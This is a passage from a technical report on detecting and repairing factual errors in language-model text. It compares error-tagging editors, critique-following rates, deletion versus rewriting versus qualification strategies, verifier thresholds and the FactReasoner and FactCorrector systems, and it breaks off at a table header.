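The two approaches also combine well. A program can make the simple substitutions, and the model can rewrite only the sentences where substitution would break the grammar or the argument. If the model returns edit records like those in CLFEC instead of a new text, the program can still guarantee that the rest of the text stays the same.

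### One model that tags and edits

The third option drops the separate critique. A single model copies out the text, marking each error with its type and inserting the correction. FAVA, the model introduced in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), does this for six types of error. The paper's examples are about the footballer Lionel Messi, and the table's last column shows how common each type was among the errors people marked in text by Llama 2 70B.

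| Type | Example | Usual repair | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 (it was the 24th) | Replace the detail | 55.7% |
| Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | Replace the phrase | 2.8% |
| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | Remove | 19.9% |
| Invented | Messi is known for his "airplane kick" | Remove | 9.5% |
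| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | Remove | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing to his family | Remove | 6.3% |

In this report's terms, the first three types are contradicted claims, while unverifiable claims and most invented ones are absent claims. Subjective statements are different because a report may legitimately contain opinions.

To train FAVA, Mishra and colleagues used language models to insert errors into correct passages. They sampled about 30,000 Wikipedia articles and had ChatGPT rewrite a passage from each in a style such as a blog post or a tweet, then added 5,000 passages based on question-and-answer pairs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted the errors one type at a time and tagged each change. A program removed the tags to produce the faulty text used as training input, and reversed the changes to produce the tagged correction used as the target output.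 During training, FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, also received the original Wikipedia passage mixed with four others, so it had to identify the relevant one. In use, it receives five retrieved passages.

Mishra and colleagues tested the edits on biographies by three models, using FActScore to estimate the percentage of facts that were right.

| Editor | Biographies by ChatGPT | By Alpaca 13B | By Alpaca 7B |
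| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| ChatGPT | 58.6% | 42.0% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 62.7% | 43.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.7% | 48.6% | 32.2% |
| FAVA | 70.0% | 51.8% | 43.2% |

FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets of biographies. Several others made the biographies less accurate, including ChatGPT editing its own text with retrieved evidence. However, FActScore doesn't penalise lost content, and FAVA deletes errors of four of its six types, so some of its gain may come from making the biographies shorter.

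FAVA also scored higher with better evidence. In a separate test on the Alpaca 13B biographies, it scored 44.2% with one retrieved passage, 47.0% with five, and 50.1% when one of the passages was the introduction to an article about the right person.

FAVA's F1 for identifying the types of error in a sentence was 48.1% on ChatGPT's text and 47.2% on Llama 2's. GPT-4 scored 34.2% and 42.5%, but it had no retrieved evidence. On ChatGPT's text, FAVA's F1 was only 16.7% for invented claims and 35.3% for unverifiable ones. Mishra and colleagues point out that confirming something doesn't exist can require searching many documents, and FAVA receives only five.

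### The financial follow-up

*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) adapts the method to answers about company finances, replacing the "invented" and "subjective" types with "numerical" and "temporal", which suit the material better. In one example, a correct sentence describes a company's bonds as "due September 2018". The corrupted version changes the date to "August 2008" and adds a sentence about confidential environmental projects. The model should put both dates side by side in a "temporal" tag, with "September 2018" marked for insertion and "August 2008" for deletion. It should tag the added sentence as unverifiable without offering a replacement.

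About a third of the 36,000 training examples contain no errors, which should discourage the model from marking correct text. A program checked the artificial errors, discarded examples with broken tags or inconsistent content, and repaired some smaller faults, such as a wrong error type.

The best of the tuned models, based on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, detected errors better than OpenAI's o3. Its F1 for deciding whether there was an error at all was 97.5%, against 90.3% for o3, and its overall score with error types was 93.8% against 71.9%. The edits tell a different story. Three models judged the accuracy of the edited answers:

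| Editor | Judged by GPT-4 Turbo | By o3-mini | By Llama Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 40.1% | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| o3, prompted | 91.0% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Phi-4, tuned | 91.4% | 84.6% | 86.0% |

Two of the three judges preferred o3's edits, and on FAVA's own data all three did. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 checks facts better but follows the tag format less consistently, which would lower its detection score without making the corrected text worse. The tuned model also had an advantage because it was trained on artificial errors like those in the test. A small tuned model is therefore a good choice when computing costs matter, but a strong general model with a clear prompt probably produces better edits.

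### How often models carry out critiques

A rewriting model doesn't always follow the critiques it is given. For Detect, Critique, Refine, researchers read 50 revised summaries from each rewriting model and checked whether the model had fixed each marked span according to its critique. On average, GPT-4 followed 92% of the critiques per summary, the tuned Llama 3 model 96%, and the tuned Llama 2 model 69%.

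If a report has ten critiques and the model carries out each one independently with 92% probability, it has only a 43% chance of carrying out all ten (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43).

The figures are from 2024, but later evidence suggests that the problem persists in better models. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models still resisted external feedback, and that varying how their answers were sampled helped only modestly. The researchers ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but didn't find the cause.

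How much detail the critique contains also matters. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic for Chinese grammar that examines an attempted correction and tells a rewriting model what is still wrong. With an untuned Qwen3-8B as the rewriting model, full critiques raised the score from 19.0% without a critic to 46.4% after one round, but telling the model only whether its answer was correct, without saying where or why it was wrong, gave no improvement (18.5%). The score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall.

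### The minimal-edit instruction

Rewriting prompts usually instruct the model to change as little as possible. The prompt in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* reads, "Make the minimum number of changes when doing the refinement." The stricter prompts in CLFEC instruct the model to keep the length and structure, not to add or delete words for fluency, and to leave a passage alone if it is ambiguous or the model can't confidently identify an error.

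These instructions have a limited effect. The CLFEC models edited clean paragraphs in spite of theirs. In the Detect, Critique, Refine tests, the researchers counted the words that each model inserted, deleted or substituted in the summaries it edited:

| Rewriting model | Short summaries (about 53 words) | Longer summaries (about 234 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned Llama 3 | 22 words | 62 words |
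| GPT-4 | 33 words | 111 words |
| Tuned Llama 2 | 44 words | 133 words |

GPT-4's edits to the longer summaries came to 47% of the original length. Some of these summaries needed several corrections, and the researchers judged from examples that the revisions still preserved the meaning, style and structure, but few people would call edits of that size minimal. The tuned Llama 3 model changed the least and also carried out the most critiques, so a model can follow critiques without heavy rewriting.

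A model that follows the instruction strictly will correct the cost of the bridge but keep the "bargain" sentence, because no critique mentions that sentence. A better instruction would allow changes outside the marked spans only where a correction makes another statement false or ungrammatical, and would ask the model to list those changes.

### Conflicting critiques

Two critiques can each be right and still be incompatible. One critic might replace "£6 million" with "£41 million". Another might replace "at a cost of £6 million" with "£6 million over budget", which the evidence also supports. A model that combined both edits could write that the bridge opened "£41 million over budget", which is false. Because the two spans overlap, a program can detect the conflict before the rewrite and return the edits to the critic, who can choose one or merge them. Conflicts between distant sentences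 are harder to catch. If two critiques give different figures for the same cost in different chapters, someone has to compare their replacements.

Conflicts can also arise between rounds. In one sentence about technology and national security, Chang and colleagues' critic correctly flagged a missing phrase. It then alternated between two acceptable replacements, roughly "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", and always recommended the one the text didn't use. A record of earlier revisions would let the system stop when it returns to wording it has already rejected.

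### Keeping the edits that most critiques produce

Chang and colleagues also use disagreement between critiques to filter out bad edits:

1. The critic writes several critiques of the same text independently.
2. The rewriting model produces a separate revision from each critique.
3. A program compares each revision with the text and lists the insertions, deletions and replacements, character by character.
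4. The program applies only the edits that appear in more than half of the revisions. The type of edit, the position and the content all have to match.

With four critiques, an edit needs three votes. Comparing the edits avoids having to decide whether two differently worded critiques mean the same thing.

| Rewriting model | Critiques | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
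| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 1 | 47.6% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 4 | 54.8% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| Tuned Qwen3-8B | 1 | 57.0% | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Tuned Qwen3-8B | 4 | 59.7% | 45.5% | 56.2% |

The vote raised precision and slightly lowered recall, which is worthwhile when most of the text is already sound. Requiring more votes raised precision and lowered recall further, and a threshold near half worked best. Using more than four critiques brought little further benefit. The main drawback is that the untuned model and the critic together generated 294 tokens per sentence with four critiques, compared with 45 for a direct correction.

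Nobody has shown that the gains carry over from grammar to facts. As with critiques, a vote among revisions can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Exact matching may also discard good corrections, because "£41 million" and "£41m" would split the vote. If the revisions rephrase a sentence differently, some parts of an edit may win a majority while others lose, which could garble the sentence. Comparing whole replacements, as suggested earlier, would probably be safer if numbers and dates are in a standard form.

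## Choosing whether to delete, replace or rewrite

Before a model edits a flagged claim, someone has to decide what kind of edit it should make. The system can delete the claim, substitute text from the source, rewrite the claim, qualify it so that it asserts less, or leave it in place with a visible warning. Suppose the report on local transport gives June as the month the Harwick bridge opened, when the evidence gives May:

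| Action | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | The Harwick bridge opened in June 2019. |
| Delete | (nothing) |
| Substitute source text | The Harwick bridge opened to traffic in May 2019. |
| Rewrite | The Harwick bridge opened in May 2019. |
| Qualify | The Harwick bridge opened in 2019. |
| Warn | The Harwick bridge opened in June 2019 [the source gives May]. |

### Contradicted and absent claims

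A claim that the source contradicts usually needs to be replaced. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a text mentions "SuperWidget v2.1" but the source has v2.2, and the correction changes only the version number. Deleting the claim would leave out a fact that the source provides. Hedging would be worse than deleting, because a phrase like "may have opened in June" still gives the reader the wrong month.

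For an absent claim, the choice is between deletion, qualification and a warning.

Microsoft's *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024) describes a simpler rule for a commercial product. The system may remove a flagged sentence if none of its content is related to the source. Otherwise, a model rewrites it. But a sentence can be related to the source and still make a claim that isn't in it. For example, if the source describes the Harwick bridge without naming its designer, "A Danish firm designed the Harwick bridge" would go to the rewriting model, which would have no designer's name to substitute.

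People who correct answers by hand combine these actions. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people fix answers written by language models. One answer gave David Sandberg's first film as *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, from 1993, and said it won the Palme d'Or. The participant replaced the title and year with *Lights Out* and 2016, then deleted the sentence about the prize, which described the wrong film.

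### Three repair strategies on the same answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three of the five actions using RAGTruth's 2,700 test texts. A fine-tuned Llama 2 detector flagged 916 of the texts. RAGTruth's annotators had marked errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 texts with errors, so no strategy could repair them. The detector was the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably have flagged a noisier set.

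The system then worked through the 916 answers claim by claim:

1. A rule-based program split them into 7,926 claims.
2. A verifier, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether the source supported each claim. Its support score was P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)), where P is the probability that the model gave to each reply.
3. Claims that scored at least 0.50 stayed as they were. The other 3,014 went to repair.

The deletion strategy removes all 3,014 claims. The substitution strategy replaces each claim with the source fragment that overlaps most with it, or deletes the claim if that fails. The rewriting strategy first has a smaller Qwen model rewrite the claim, and if that fails, it falls back on substitution and then deletion.

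A new version has to pass what Mulakkayala and colleagues call a do-no-harm gate. The gate looks for numbers, dates and names that don't appear in the source, and the verifier checks the edited text again.

Three models then judged every version of every answer and counted an answer as faulty if they marked any span in it as unsupported. A few entries in this table were calculated from the paper's other figures.

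| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims rewritten | – | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | – | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | – | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Claims retained | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text retained | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
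| Judged faulty by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three strategies helped, according to all three judges. Deletion reduced judged errors most but kept the least text, while rewriting reduced them least and kept the most. The differences between neighbouring strategies were all statistically significant, except the one between substitution and rewriting under Llama.

The "rewriting" strategy deleted 54% of the claims sent to repair, rewrote 30% and replaced 15% with source text. The comparison is therefore between deleting every claim that looks doubtful and deleting about half of them. Only 913 of the small model's 1,686 proposed rewrites passed the gate, so a stronger rewriting model might do better.

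### What the edits looked like

The recorded outputs include one claim from each of RAGTruth's three tasks. The deletion strategy removed all three.

| Original claim | Source text substituted | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "She could face 15 years in prison." |
| "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |
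| "Scroll down to the Default browser section." | An instruction, labelled as step 4, to scroll down to the "Web browser section" | "Scroll down to see the Web browser section." |

In the first example, the arrest date has no support but the possible criminal sentence does. Deletion loses both, while replacing or rewriting keeps the supported half. This is partly because the splitter left two facts in one claim. If it had separated them, deletion would have removed only the date. Better splitting would probably narrow the gap between the strategies.

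In the second example, the substitution strategy failed by replacing a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a complaint about its menu. The new sentence passed the gate because it came from the source. The gate tests whether the evidence supports a replacement, but not whether the replacement is about the same thing as the original claim. The study's retention figures also count the menu sentence as retained content.

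### The threshold

The verifier sends a claim to repair if its support score is below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more edits. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the verifier's flags with RAGTruth's human labels to see how often it was right. They could match 6,921 of the claims to exact positions in the text, and 1,206 of those overlapped a marked error.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
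| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 46.4% | 78.9% | 0.585 |
| 0.30 | 2,390 | 42.3% | 83.9% | 0.563 |
| 0.50 (used in the study) | 2,584 | 40.1% | 85.8% | 0.546 |
| 0.70 | 2,859 | 37.0% | 87.8% | 0.521 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 33.1% | 91.0% | 0.486 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier caught 85.8% of the marked errors, but only 40.1% of its flags were right. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would have avoided 534 flags, of which 83 were marked errors, so the annotators had found nothing wrong with about 84% of the claims scored between 0.10 and 0.50. F1 was highest at the lowest threshold in the table, so an even lower threshold might have scored better.

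No threshold in the table gets precision above 50%, even though the verifier ranks claims well. A randomly chosen marked error gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen unmarked claim about 88% of the time. Precision is low because unmarked claims outnumber errors by almost five to one, and 1,098 unmarked claims scored below 0.10. The imbalance would be far greater in a report by a current model, so precision would be even lower.

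Some of those apparent false flags are probably real errors that the annotators missed. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The 40.1% figure is therefore probably too low, although nobody has recalculated it with the new labels.

The same uncertainty affects the study's most alarming result, that the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers with no marked errors. On those answers, the deletion strategy kept 74.6% of the text and the rewriting strategy kept 90.0%. The study doesn't show how many of the answers were really sound, so we can't tell whether the edits did harm. The 176 are also an unusual group because, according to the labels, the detector had already wrongly flagged them. It correctly passed over another 1,581 clean answers. Across both groups, the system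 edited about 8% of clean answers, so screening whole answers first prevented much unnecessary editing.

A single threshold also works differently on different tasks. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier sent 49.6% of the claims in question-answering texts to repair, compared with 34.3% in summaries. The median support score was 0.971 for summaries but only 0.562 for question answering, close enough to the threshold that a slight change in the score could decide whether the system edited a typical claim. The obvious remedy is to set a threshold for each task using a labelled sample, but Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test this.

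### How far to trust the judges

The strategies rank in the same order under every judge, but the size of the effect varies widely. Deletion reduced judged errors by 39.2 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 26.1 with Llama and 4.3 with Gemma. Rewriting reduced them by 28.4 points with Qwen and 1.5 with Gemma.

Before any repair, Gemma flagged 97.7% of the answers with no marked errors as faulty, so it could hardly have shown a large improvement. Qwen and Llama also flagged most of these answers, at 74.4% and 78.4%. Qwen was also the verifier that decided which claims to repair, so it was partly grading its own decisions, which may be why it shows the biggest gains.

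Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa against RAGTruth's labels on the original answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The direction of the results is therefore much more believable than the exact percentages.

Answer length may partly explain even the ranking of deletion, replacement and rewriting. An answer counts as faulty if a judge marks a single span, so a shorter answer gives the judge fewer chances to find a fault, regardless of which claims the repair removed. The study didn't include a control that deleted the same number of claims at random, which would show how much of deletion's lead comes from length.

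No one read the repaired answers to judge whether they were complete, helpful or fluent. Readers might prefer an answer that keeps 80% of the text but has a few more errors, or they might prefer a shorter, safer one. For this reason, Mulakkayala and colleagues decline to recommend a strategy.

### Making a claim less specific

The Leiden study left out qualification, which can preserve part of a claim that deletion would remove. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that names the place and year an agreement was signed, when the evidence confirms only that it was signed in Geneva. Their system keeps the place and drops the year.

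For each claim, the system writes one vaguer version and scores both versions against the evidence. It keeps the original if its score is above one threshold, uses the vaguer version if its score is above another, and otherwise deletes the claim. Huang and colleagues tested this on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 had written in answer to the LongFact questions. They measured utility as the average number of points per claim, with 1 point for a supported claim in its original form, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version, 0 for a deletion and −1 for an unsupported claim left in the text.

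| Policy | Claims left in the text | Share supported | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or delete | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

The calibrated system set its two thresholds on separate labelled examples. It used the pair with the highest utility among those that kept the share of unsupported claims left in the text below 10% with 95% confidence.

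Calibrating the thresholds mattered more than adding the option to make claims vaguer. The published totals imply that the fixed thresholds made about 2,100 claims vaguer, and the calibrated ones only about 260. The calibrated system kept 262 more claims than simple deletion did, and only about 17 of these were unsupported. This gain outweighs the added errors, but it is small because most of the draft was already sound.

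Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, make a claim less specific over a longer series of steps. For example, an exact birth date can become a month and year, then only a year. The writing model scores its confidence in each version without consulting any evidence, and the system picks the most specific version whose score is above a threshold.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

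information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" is true of fewer people, so it scores higher for information, at 0.39 compared with 0.28 for "born in England". Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none. When claims were replaced with vaguer ones, error averaged over the levels of information retained was 21% lower than with deletion on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact, across five models and a range of thresholds.

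Making too many claims vaguer produces empty prose. With a strict threshold, one edited answer about a silent friend suggested that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". In 100 blind comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reader, found the edited answer more useful 58 times and the original 21 times. But for answers by GPT-5.2, the strongest writer in the test, the original won 12 of 20 comparisons and the edited version won three. In many of those, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. In a report by a current model, vaguer wording is therefore suitable for claims that have failed a check against evidence, but it is a poor way to treat claims in which the model merely has low confidence.

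Adding a hedge is a different and riskier kind of qualification. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that the original paragraph didn't support, compared with 0.04 in the authors' own text. Two PhD students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and found that its retractions were mostly right, but that most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

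Astra added almost no such qualifications when asked only to polish the text. When asked to make it scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, it added about 80% as many as under the peer-review prompt. A general request to "fix unsupported claims" could easily have the same effect. It is safer to put the exact qualification in the critique and tell the model in the prompt to add no others. An AI judge may not catch the problem, since AI reviewers scored heavily qualified revisions higher, while people in a small study found them harder to read.

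### Leaving a warning

A warning leaves the text unchanged and lets the reader decide whether to trust it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) reports that people preferred answers in which every phrase was coloured by its factuality score and found them easier to check than plain text.

Colouring a doubtful phrase doesn't show the reader what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the concern about each and offers ways to respond. In a study with 18 people, checking was more efficient and took less effort with the tool than with confidence cues alone. A critique already contains most of what such a tool shows, because its reason explains the problem and its replacement offers a response.

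Readers may still prefer not to see the errors. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people answers with the doubtful content highlighted, deleted or made vague. People trusted the answers more when this content was deleted or made vague than when it was highlighted, and thought the answers were just as good. But human annotators had identified the errors, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. A real detector misses some errors, and readers who see no marks have no reason to look for them. In earlier interviews with six people, most wanted a small mark, "[..]", wherever the system had deleted something. In a finished report, a list of changes at the end would also show readers what had been deleted.

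### A working rule

The following rule is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Have a second verifier, from a different model family, check the flagged claim against all the evidence. If it finds support, leave the claim alone.
2. If the evidence contradicts the claim and supplies the right detail, replace that detail. Rewrite the sentence only if the new detail doesn't fit.
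3. If the evidence supports part of the claim, keep that part and delete the rest.
4. If the evidence supports a less specific version, use it, provided that it still tells the reader something worth knowing.
5. If the evidence supports none of the claim, delete it along with anything that depends on it. If the argument can't do without it, keep it with a warning until someone has looked for more evidence.
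6. Reject any replacement that adds unsupported facts or changes the subject, then delete the claim or add a warning instead.

The rule has no step for replacing text with whole passages from the source. In the Leiden study, replacement kept less text than rewriting and reduced judged errors by only one to three points more. It makes sense mainly where the exact wording matters, as in a contract or instructions.

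The support score can determine how much the system does without supervision. Automatic edits should require a very low score, such as below 0.10 for the Leiden verifier, because a wrong deletion removes a sound claim that the reader never sees. Claims with middling scores should get at most a warning, which wastes only a moment of the reader's time if it is wrong. The right cut-offs will differ for another verifier or another kind of text.

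## Checking the revised text

A rewriting model's output usually reads well even when the edits are bad, so a person or an automated checker has to compare it with the original and the evidence. The check must confirm that the flagged errors are gone, no new ones have appeared, and the correct content is still there.

Suppose a model has revised "The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £6 million". As before, the true cost was £41 million, and £6 million was only the overspend. Each of these revisions fails a different part of the check:

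| Revision | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £35 million. | The cost is still wrong. |
| The Harwick bridge opened in 2019 at a cost of £41 million, as the council had approved. | The last clause is a new error. |
| The Harwick bridge cost £41 million. | The opening date is missing. |

A check that looked only at the flagged span would catch the first problem and miss the other two.

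### Precision, recall at K and retention

Because an editor can raise factual precision just by deleting doubtful claims, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, also use two measures from earlier work on long answers. If a text has n claims and the evidence supports S of them:

- Precision = S ÷ n
- Recall at K = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

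K is the number of supported claims that a complete text should contain. For a correction, a natural choice for K is the number of supported claims in the original, so that recall falls if the revision has fewer. The most useful definition of retention here is the share of the original's supported claims that are still in the revision.

Suppose a text has 20 claims, 14 of them supported, and K is 14. Editor A deletes the six unsupported claims and four supported ones. Editor B repairs four of the six unsupported claims and keeps everything else.

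| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 14 | F1 at 14 | Sound claims retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | – |
| Editor A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Editor B | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100% |

Editor A scores higher on precision, and Editor B on F1. Most people would want Editor B's version, though it still has two errors.

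The result depends on K. If K were 11 or less, Editor A would have the higher F1. If K were 20, Editor A's version (0.67) would score below the original (0.70). Marinescu and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per text in each data set. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the median can be far too high or too low for a particular text.

Recall at K counts the supported claims in the revised text without checking whether they were in the original. An editor who replaced the text with 14 new supported claims would score 1.00 on precision, recall and F1 while retaining none of the original's sound claims. To measure retention, a person or model has to check separately whether each sound claim from the original appears in the revision.

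### How FactReasoner judges a claim

All these scores depend on a checker that decides which claims are supported. FactReasoner makes that decision with a graph that links claims to retrieved passages. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and each passage from a reliable source starts with 99%. A language model then judges whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The model's confidence in that judgement becomes the strength of the link.

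In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. If we ignore the small chance that a passage is wrong, the weight for the claim is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. With a 1% chance of error in each passage, it is 0.32. If a further search finds a passage that contradicts the opposing one but doesn't mention the claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.59. FactReasoner counts a claim as supported if its probability is above 0.5, so the new passage reverses the verdict.

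In the tests, links between passages made almost no difference, because most of the linked passages agreed. Comparing every claim with every retrieved passage helped far more, because a passage found for one claim often contained the evidence needed to check another claim. The table shows results for 157 biographies in which people had labelled every claim. All the checkers used Llama 3.1 70B and received the same claims and passages.

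| Checker | Precision reported | Average error per biography | F1 for finding supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 0.62 | – | – |
| VeriScore | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| FactReasoner, each claim's own passages | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| FactVerify | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| FActScore | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| FactReasoner, all passages | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The same texts score from 0.38 to 0.60 depending on the checker, so a precision figure means little without naming the checker used. The original and corrected versions of a text also have to be scored with the same checker and the same splitter. FActScore's average looks almost as good as FactReasoner's, but its errors on individual biographies were larger and partly cancelled each other out.

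Even the best checker was off by an average of 0.11 per biography, or three to four claims out of 31. That is too large an error for judging corrections to a report in which only 2% of the claims are wrong. Comparing two versions of a text is easier than measuring either one, since the checker should make the same mistakes on the unchanged sentences. The changed sentences still need a better check.

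### The FactCorrector loop

FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe, is a correction system built around FactReasoner. It works in a loop:

1. FactReasoner splits the answer into claims, searches Google for passages about each one, builds the graph and measures precision. If precision has reached a preset threshold, the loop ends.
2. The program labels each claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below and unverified if it is exactly 0.5, which usually means that no passage bears on it.
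3. A rewriting model receives the answer, the false and unverified claims, and every passage linked to a false claim, marked as supporting or contradicting it.
4. The model writes a corrected answer. It has instructions to remove unverified claims that the passages can't settle.
5. FactReasoner measures the new answer. If precision has risen, the new answer replaces the old one and the loop repeats. Otherwise the program discards the new answer and stops.

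Because the graph connects claims to all the passages, the rewriting model receives evidence that a claim-by-claim search would have missed. But it gets no spans or suggested replacements, and its prompt includes an instruction not to copy the original answer, which is nearly the opposite of asking for minimal edits. The acceptance rule doesn't correct for this, because it is based only on precision. Editor A's version would pass, and the loop would then end because precision can't go above 1.00.

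### VELI5 and the main results

To test FactCorrector, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues created VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions with answers and corrections. The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's highest-voted ones, and Mixtral 8x22B wrote the other half after being instructed to answer incorrectly.

Many of the artificial errors are far more blatant than those in a report by a current model. One answer includes the claim that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous "by using his real name". FactCorrector also wrote the corrections that the paper calls "ground-truth", so they are less authoritative than the term suggests. Grading another system by its similarity to them partly measures how much that system resembles FactCorrector.

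The main experiment avoids that problem by using FactReasoner to score the corrections of 200 VELI5 answers. It compares FactCorrector with four simpler correctors. CRITIC repeatedly searches and revises. RAC checks and corrects each claim using only the passages found for that claim. The other two each use a single prompt. One relies on the model's memory, and the other uses passages found by searching for the question. The table gives average precision after correction with four different models.

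| Corrector | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 small | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| CRITIC | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| RAC | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rewrite from memory | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Rewrite from a search for the question | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FactCorrector | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for RAC and for each of the single prompts. (One of the paper's tables gives 0.82 instead of 0.84 for gpt-oss.) With three of the four models, though, the rewrite from memory came within 0.02 of FactCorrector or beat it, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit discussions in training.

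FactCorrector's lead is smaller elsewhere. On biographies written by ChatGPT, its relative gain in precision was 0.39, compared with 0.385 for both RAC and the search-based rewrite. Relative gain is the change in precision divided by the average of the scores before and after. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, FactCorrector was significantly better than RAC in four and significantly better than the search-based rewrite in three. These results are much weaker than the paper's conclusion that FactCorrector "consistently and significantly outperforms all baselines".

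Some of the gain in precision probably comes from added material. With Mixtral, the average VELI5 answer grew from 8 claims to 15. If the model had fixed nothing and added seven supported claims, precision would still have risen from 0.70 to about 0.84, and that rise is more than half of the measured improvement. In one example, a three-sentence answer about rainbows and polarised light became ten sentences, three of which make the same point. Expanding an answer this much is closer to writing a new one than to correcting the old one, though a reader may welcome the fuller answer.

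Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also used VELI5 to train a small Granite model that corrects an answer in a single call. Its corrections improved VELI5 answers according to every scoring model, but hardly changed the precision of the biographies.

### Texts that were already accurate

A corrector's behaviour on sound text matters more as drafts improve. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on 200 answers to history questions, written by Llama 3.3 70B:

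| Corrector | Scored by Llama | By Mixtral | By Granite | By gpt-oss |
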